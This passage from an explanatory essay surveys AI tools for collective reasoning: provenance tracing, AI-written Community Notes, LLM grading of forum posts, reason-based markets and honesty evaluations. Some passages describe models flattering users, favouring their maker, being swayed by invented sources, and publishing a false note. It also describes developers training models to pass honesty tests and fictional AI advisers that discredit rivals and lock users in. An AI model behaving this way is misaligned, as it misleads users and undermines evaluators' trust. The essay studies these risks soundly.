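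In the Mill Road example, the council report might have taken its 8% from a local newspaper, which took it from a traders' association that surveyed 40 shops and heard back from 12. A reader who could see this chain would probably give the figure less weight. If the association later cited the council report as confirmation of its survey, the tracer should not count the report as new evidence.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building the system, but worries that errors could accumulate when models work from the output of other models. Suppose a chain has ten links and a model judges each correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it judges the whole chain correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, the model would have to judge each link correctly about 99.5% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, because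 a model that misreads one kind of statistical table will probably misread others like it.

When an AI answer cites no sources, its claims may be impossible to trace. Forethought would treat such answers as weak sources, which would give developers a reason to make their models' output easier to check.

Forethought notes that the links are largely objective, but it lists judging credibility as a challenge for its design, because those judgments are more subjective and might have to differ from user to user.

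### The epistemic stack

Goldhaber and Sourbut's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* (December 2025) bases its whole proposal on that distinction. It calls for a "full epistemic stack", three layers of technology that each draw on the one below.

The lowest layer, ingestion, records observations and data along with who produced them. Someone's word may be enough for a trivial claim, but for more important ones people might want a source whose reputation for honesty is at stake, or a cryptographic guarantee, perhaps from a device that digitally signs its recordings.

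The structure layer records how claims relate to one another. One part, inference, covers what each claim rests on, such as the 12 replies from Mill Road. The other part, discourse, covers what other people have said in response, such as a bus company's argument that the lane brought more shoppers into town. Goldhaber and Sourbut think people can agree much more easily on the state of a debate, including the best case for each side and its biggest weaknesses, than on who is right.

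People and applications reach conclusions in the assessment layer. Goldhaber and Sourbut think some earlier technologies could not spread widely because they assigned explicit probabilities too rigidly or applied fixed rules regardless of context. People weigh many things, including their own observations, a speaker's record and the quality of a method, and they differ, for good and bad reasons, in what they emphasise. They may not trust a tool that imposes a single formula. Goldhaber and Sourbut therefore want trust to be "late-binding", a programming term for choices that a program makes only when it runs. The shared record would contain as few opinions as possible, and users and applications would decide how much to trust its contents when they had a question to answer.

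On Mill Road, one reader might ignore any survey with fewer than 100 replies and find no good evidence that the lane did harm, while another might take the 12 shopkeepers' experience seriously and find some. Both would be looking at the same record and could see exactly where they disagreed.

An open record would attract people who leave out sources or point to the wrong ones. Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest that several institutions, like public libraries, could each maintain records that outsiders could endorse or criticise. Alternatively, anyone could contribute, and the assessment layer would have to filter the results. They concede that a cult could probably build its own stack, though doing so would be inconvenient. One safeguard is that people could only add to the record of a debate, so an attempt to discredit an argument would appear beside it as another entry.

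They also concede that bias can return whenever someone summarises or assesses the record. This could happen often, because they expect few people to use the lower layers directly. Most would see the results through chatbots, encyclopedias and social media, whose developers would make many of the decisions about what to trust.

One entrant in the Future of Life Foundation's (FLF) 2026 competition wanted people, rather than AI, to assess arguments. Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, describes HowTruthful, a website where users rate a statement on a five-point scale after reading the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page, with its own rating and pros and cons. For the competition, Lewis built AI tools that break essays and videos into statements and link them together, but kept assessment "an exclusively human task". FLF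 awarded the entry $5,000 and called it promising, though the judges were divided about the interface.

Even this limited role requires some judgement from the AI. It has to decide which statements support which, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. Lewis's example, changing "It looks blue" to "The sky looks blue", is easy. But in a political argument, the choice of what "it" refers to might favour one side, so Lewis lets users supervise and override the AI.

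### Is checking most of the work?

In an April 2026 comment on Forethought's newsletter, Sourbut argued that, apart from motivating people, most of the task is checking, which includes tracing where a claim came from, gathering the best arguments on each side and finding reasons to discount a witness. Sourbut reasoned that almost everything people know beyond what they can directly sense has reached them through a long series of others who repeated, reinterpreted and combined it. AI would help mainly by reducing the effort this clerical work takes, and less by knowing more or having better insights.

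FLF took the same view when it announced its competition, but Sourbut co-wrote the announcement, so it is not independent support. One of the competition's test cases, the origin of COVID-19, is mixed evidence for the claim. In 2024 Saar Wilf, the founder of the group Rootclaim, debated the question with Peter Miller for 15 hours, with $100,000 at stake. Two expert judges decided clearly in favour of natural spread from animals. But according to FLF, six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

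A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of a hypothesis and multiplies them by a number for each piece of evidence, so disagreements compound. Two analysts who differ by a factor of 10 in the same direction on each of ten pieces end up 10 billion times apart. Checking can reveal a misquoted source or evidence counted twice, but it often can't settle how much a genuine piece of evidence should count. The wide spread among the six results also supports Goldhaber and Sourbut's doubts about explicit probabilities, since a reader who saw only one result could easily put too much faith in it.

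Better checking might still have helped in the debate itself. Rootclaim thinks it lost partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more, and a good searchable record would have reduced that advantage. In another test case, whether eggs are healthy, the difficulty starts earlier, with working out what to ask and how anyone could know the answer. FLF comments that this is sometimes more than half of the challenge.

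### Who sets the weights

Forethought's tools and the stack overlap, although the tools would give readers a score or a warning and the stack would give them a record that they or their software would weigh. Users of Forethought's tracker could read the individual evaluations, change the method and choose their own trusted sources. Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest storing ready-made assessments for common settings, which would work much like Forethought's standard scores. Forethought's *Oly Sourbut* page lists Sourbut as a co-author of the sketches that include the tracker, so one person helped to design both the tracker and the stack. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026) calls the sketched technologies "(overly-)specific", which suggests that their designers aren't attached to the details.

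Most people will presumably keep the default settings, so under either design whoever chose those settings would do much of the weighing. If people choose their own weights, lying becomes harder to deter. In the earlier illustration, a lie gained the liar 10 and the penalty for exposure was 50. If only 30% of the audience used settings that count the statement as a lie, and the penalty fell proportionally to 15, a liar would expect to gain until the chance of exposure reached 67%, up from 20%.

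A single set of weights has the opposite drawback, because everyone who relies on it sees the same mistakes. A tracker could reduce this problem by showing how a rating changes under several reasonable sets of weights. For the invented pundit, the prediction score would vary only from 0.55 to 0.65, but the fact score would range from 0.33 to 0.67, depending on how readers judged one disputed claim about the minimum wage.

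## What the 2025 prototypes showed, and whether people will trust the right tools

In March 2025 Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, hosted a hackathon for AI-for-epistemics projects. About 40 participants had roughly eight hours to build something. The judges saw nine projects, and three winners split $10,000. In an opening speech, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit said the main challenge was finding evidence that a tool improved people's thinking and wasn't just fun to play with.

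One winning project, by Panda Smith and Charlie George, used language models to look for errors serious enough to justify retracting a published paper. It relied on reasoning about the paper's content and ignored clues such as who had written it. Smith and George ran it on 100 papers, while many hackathon projects show only one or two examples that happen to work. A user who tried it later reported that it gave their first paper a 90% retraction score despite finding most of it fine, and about 85% on a second run. The two scores were close, so averaging more runs would hardly have helped. The user's second paper produced no output at first, and every later submission ended in an error message. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, replied that people at a hackathon are trying to get something that works at all.

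The Future of Life Foundation's AI for Human Reasoning fellowship gave people more time, running for 12 weeks from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. It was a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows planned and built pilot tools for epistemics and coordination, then presented them to possible funders. The projects closest to judging arguments included a bot that writes Community Notes, a system that grades forum posts, and a market that runs on written reasons.

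### Community Notes for everything

The Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* explains that Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. As a simplified example, suppose a note needed 60% approval from each of two camps. A note approved by 95% of the first camp and 40% of the second would fail, while one approved by 65% and 62% would pass, despite its lower average.

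Forethought would extend such notes to the whole internet. An AI would write each note, backed by a longer report with the sources. Classifiers would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find the note helpful, taking into account who was likely to read that page. The browser would display the notes that passed, and readers' real reactions would serve as a check on the classifiers. Forethought guesses that covering a tweet would cost one to ten cents, shared among all its readers. *Hackathon categories* also suggests simulating raters with different biases and letting them vote.

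Predicted or simulated votes would let a note appear before any person had rated it. But on X, people rate AI-written notes through the same process as other notes, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X expects the bots to learn from these ratings to write more accurate and less biased notes, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Human raters also offer some protection against errors that a bot and a simulated rater would share if they ran on the same model.

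The drawback of X's Community Notes is that they appear too slowly for a rumour that spreads within hours. Fortune (2025) reported a study which found that X left more than 90% of notes unpublished, and that the rest took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from 100 days or more in 2022.

In *World's First AI Community Note*, the blogger nathanpmyoung describes the fellowship's bot. When enough users ask for a note on a post, a search model finds and summarises articles. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, drafts the note, then opens the linked page to check that it supports the note. Three filters remove notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes claiming that something did not happen. The bot tended to write notes of the last kind even though it had seen only a small sample of the news. Its instructions use rumours of President Trump's death in August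 2025 as an example. A good note reports that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August and links to the source, instead of calling the rumours false. People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, although its creator called it mediocre.

Other bots soon wrote far more. About 80 days after X admitted AI writers, the most successful contributor, human or AI, was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, according to the news site Indicator. Raters had found 174 of its 1,143 notes helpful, or 15%. The nine humans in the top ten had a combined rate of 19%, so the bot led because it wrote more notes. Indicator later found that by May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible notes. X's Keith Coleman took the growing number of visible AI notes as proof that people value them.

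Raters' approval is evidence that people with different politics found a note useful, which is weaker than evidence that it was true. Raters also can't stop a note from spreading before they reach a verdict. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how a false note by Zesty Walnut Grackle about the "No Kings" protests spread this way, as a screenshot. Half the notes come from eight accounts, so the choice of topics and languages depends heavily on how a few people set up their bots.

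### Grading posts and pricing reasons

Alejandro Botas, another fellow, had language models grade about a quarter of the posts published on the Effective Altruism Forum since the start of 2024. In a joint post with Matt Brooks, Botas explains that the model received each post with a rubric and relevant context from earlier posts, and returned a score from 1 to 10. Separate rubrics covered qualities such as reasoning, evidence, and whether the level of detail suited the reader. Botas left out accuracy because it was too hard to define measurably.

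Botas had no ground truth for quality, so the grades were compared with karma, the score a post earns from readers' votes. Grades matched karma better when they came from more capable models in the GPT-5 series, or from the same model with a more careful prompt. The models also seemed to distinguish quality from controversy, since their quality scores correlated more with karma and their controversy scores more with the number of comments. Botas concludes that the grades partly track real quality. One commenter suspected that they track tone or complex language, which would also attract karma. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had scored especially high on quality.

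Karma can't show whether irrelevant details sway the grades, because the same details may sway the voters. A better test is to change one such detail and keep the rest the same. Researchers did this with a framework called CALM, adding emotional wording or invented sources to answers that AI judges assessed. The University of Notre Dame reports that even the most advanced models tested could be swayed. An obvious detail to vary for Botas's grader would be the author's identity, which Botas thinks some posts give away.

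Rob Gordon has already used the results in Winnow, a feedback tool he built during the fellowship. It offers writers five AI reviewers based on the qualities that correlated with karma. Following the reviewers' advice may help writers reason better, or it may only teach them what Forum readers vote for.

In Deliberation Markets, participants write down reasons and a language model turns them into probabilities. Goldhaber had sketched a similar process in *Hackathon categories*, in which an AI makes a forecast, people contribute information, and the AI updates the forecast. Contributors earn a score for the value of what they added, and more credit once the outcome is known.

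Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that a council will scrap a bus lane. Someone writes that two councillors have changed sides, and the model moves to 50%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which many prediction markets use, the contributor gains ln(0.5/0.2), about 0.92, if the council scraps the lane. If the council keeps the lane, the contributor loses about 0.47, because the chance given to that outcome fell from 80% to 50%. Misleading the model therefore lowers a contributor's score, as long as everyone eventually learns the answer.

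*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) argues for collecting people's reasons as well as their numbers. People read the same things, but standard theory often assumes that each person's information is independent, which makes explanations unnecessary. Suppose three people start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If they all read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. If each found separate evidence, the odds multiply to (7/3)³, and the combined estimate should be about 93%. Their numbers are the same in both cases, so a model needs their reasons to determine which estimate is right.

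*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market where people can submit bets, evidence or both, so those with good judgement can take part even if they can't explain it. A language model checks the evidence, and participants who dispute its verdict can stake money on their objection. The design could also settle questions that no event will resolve. Once a set number of pieces of evidence has arrived, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. With one possible setting, an answer backed by 60 pieces out of 100 would be picked over an answer backed by the other 40 about 88% of the time. Moving one piece from the weaker answer to the stronger would raise this only to 90%, so nobody could gain much by tampering with their own small contribution.

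This rule suits evidence that comes in similar units, such as the test questions for comparing two AI models that Hossain and colleagues use as their example throughout. It would be less useful for judging the origin of COVID-19, where analysts disagreed enormously about how much each piece of evidence should count.

### Flip tests and microlies

If AI models are going to write the notes and set the prices, people need a way to judge the models. An epistemic virtue evaluation tests whether a model is calibrated, precise, unbiased and free of flattery and manipulation. Forethought wants an open set of such tests, with leaderboards that journalists could use.

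A flip test checks for bias by swapping a detail that should make no difference. Suppose a model reads about a safety failure at the company that made it and rates the failure 4 out of 10 for seriousness. The tester puts in a rival's name, changes nothing else, and gets a 6. One such gap could be chance, but an average gap of two points across several hundred pairs would be good evidence that the model favours its maker. To test for flattery, the tester instead changes the opinion the user seems to hold. A flip test measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that underrated every company's failures by the same amount would pass.

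Microlies measure precision. Suppose a model writes that a drug trial found no side effects, when the trial found several mild ones. A grader might give 60% weight to the literal reading and 40% to the reading "no serious side effects". The grader might call the literal reading half a lie, because the effects were mild, and the other reading true. The sentence then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 lies, or 300,000 microlies if "micro" means a millionth. *Hackathon categories* proposes having people grade a small set of statements and explain their grades, then having a language model learn from these examples to grade the rest.

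A model could keep its count of microlies near zero by avoiding definite claims, so Forethought would also penalise hedging that hides what a model is claiming. It suggests changing the tests from time to time to make it harder for developers to train a model to pass them without making it more honest.

### Comparing AI with deliberation

These tests examine a model's answers, but a model that gives good answers might still affect its users badly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the effect on users directly. De Font-Reaulx was one of the fellows, and the Foundation helped fund the study.

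Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. The team took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots.

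They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model. The rest, the control group, chatted with the model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

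About 44% of those who discussed the issues said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. The average shift on each proposal also tended to go the same way as in the original poll (*p* = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for the chatbot ones). These *p*-values are evidence of a link but don't measure its strength. Hewitt and colleagues found no such link in the control group, which suggests that the content of the discussion mattered. But the control group was only a third as large, so a weak link there would have been harder to detect.

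The models did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points after those conversations, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), so the study does not clearly show that the models drove people apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users more than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this explanation.

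Agreement with a deliberative poll does not prove that a model leads people towards the truth. Most of the proposals concern what governments or companies ought to do, so there is often no fact to check. Citizens who deliberate can also share a mistake, for example if the experts who prepared their briefing left something out. A model trained on the same experts' writing might repeat the mistake and score better for it. A model might also know something that the citizens did not, and score worse for telling people. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They see a large disagreement as a reason to investigate, especially if it benefits the company that made the model.

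### Getting people to use good tools

Participants in the study gave the six models quite different ratings for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable, with DeepSeek near the top and GPT-5 near the bottom, yet all six had similar effects on their opinions. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that users will pick the best tools for themselves, because how much people liked a model was a poor guide to its effect on their beliefs.

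Forethought notes that most of its designs do the most good when they reach a lot of people, but that few people care enough to seek them out. Someone might sell a "guardian angel" against manipulation, much as companies sell antivirus software. Otherwise, developers could build the tools into browsers and social media, or supply them to experts whose work benefits everyone else, just as weather satellites improve everyone's forecasts even though most people never look at the data.

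Demand on X looks stronger than this suggests. Indicator reports that researchers estimate users there sent almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity, 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Some requests were jokes, and others may have come from people who wanted a bot to tell an opponent off. Making checking easier would not solve the problem of motivation, which Sourbut treats separately. Easy answers may also draw people away from more careful ones. Another working paper described by Indicator found that requests, notes and ratings on Community Notes all fell relative to their earlier trend after Grok arrived. If raters keep leaving, AI-written notes will lose the human check they depend on.

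Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for undeserved trust that sustains itself. It thinks a mediocre early product is a more likely cause than someone with an agenda presenting a biased tool as neutral. People use the early product because others do, and its owner has a commercial reason to let it praise itself and disparage its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a fifth of its users ask it whether something better exists. If honest advice would lead 80% of them to switch, the tool keeps 42% of its original users after five years, compared with 90% if biased advice leads only 10% to switch.

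In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which Gooen (2025) labels speculative fiction, Trump supporters, the far left and the political centre each have their own AI adviser by 2028. The most accurate adviser is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and its rivals teach their users to distrust it. The advisers bet against each other on their users' behalf, and at first the accurate one wins. Then all of them learn to agree about precise, near-term facts, while the less accurate ones develop worldviews that no bet can test. The advisers compete for people who are still undecided, and eventually nearly everyone with significant resources is locked in.

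If things went that way, reliability tracking would no longer help much, because every adviser would have a good record on whatever people could check. Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence against Gooen's story, since models from six companies moved people in similar directions. But those models were general assistants, not products built for a political faction, and the researchers assigned them at random, whereas people in Gooen's story choose advisers that already agree with them. The outcome depends largely on how much of an advantage honest AI systems will have in persuading people, which Gooen leaves open.

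Dependence on AI tools would make lock-in harder to escape. If critical thinking weakens, as Forethought fears, fewer people will be able to notice that a popular tool is misleading them.

Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can study how they work, measure how they behave and settle disputes about whether they deserve trust. Forethought also wants public-interest organisations to build the tools. These organisations may not be able to afford the computing power, but they could publish independent evaluations, which cost less and would give richer companies a reason to improve.

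The third remedy, getting early versions into use, seems to conflict with the fear of lock-in, because early versions will be worse and people may become attached to them. Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage regardless, and that the people most worried about lock-in would be wrong to leave that advantage to others. This argument is strongest for tools that check misinformation, since careless developers will soon be able to build them too. It is weaker for philosophy and other conceptual research, where Forethought worries that people will adopt tools before anyone can tell whether they help.

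Community Notes is an example of early adoption with some protection, because X publishes the data. Indicator used that data to work out that eight bots were writing half the visible notes. But an audit changes little unless people act on it. In Gooen's story, hardly anyone cares when evaluators identify the most accurate adviser.
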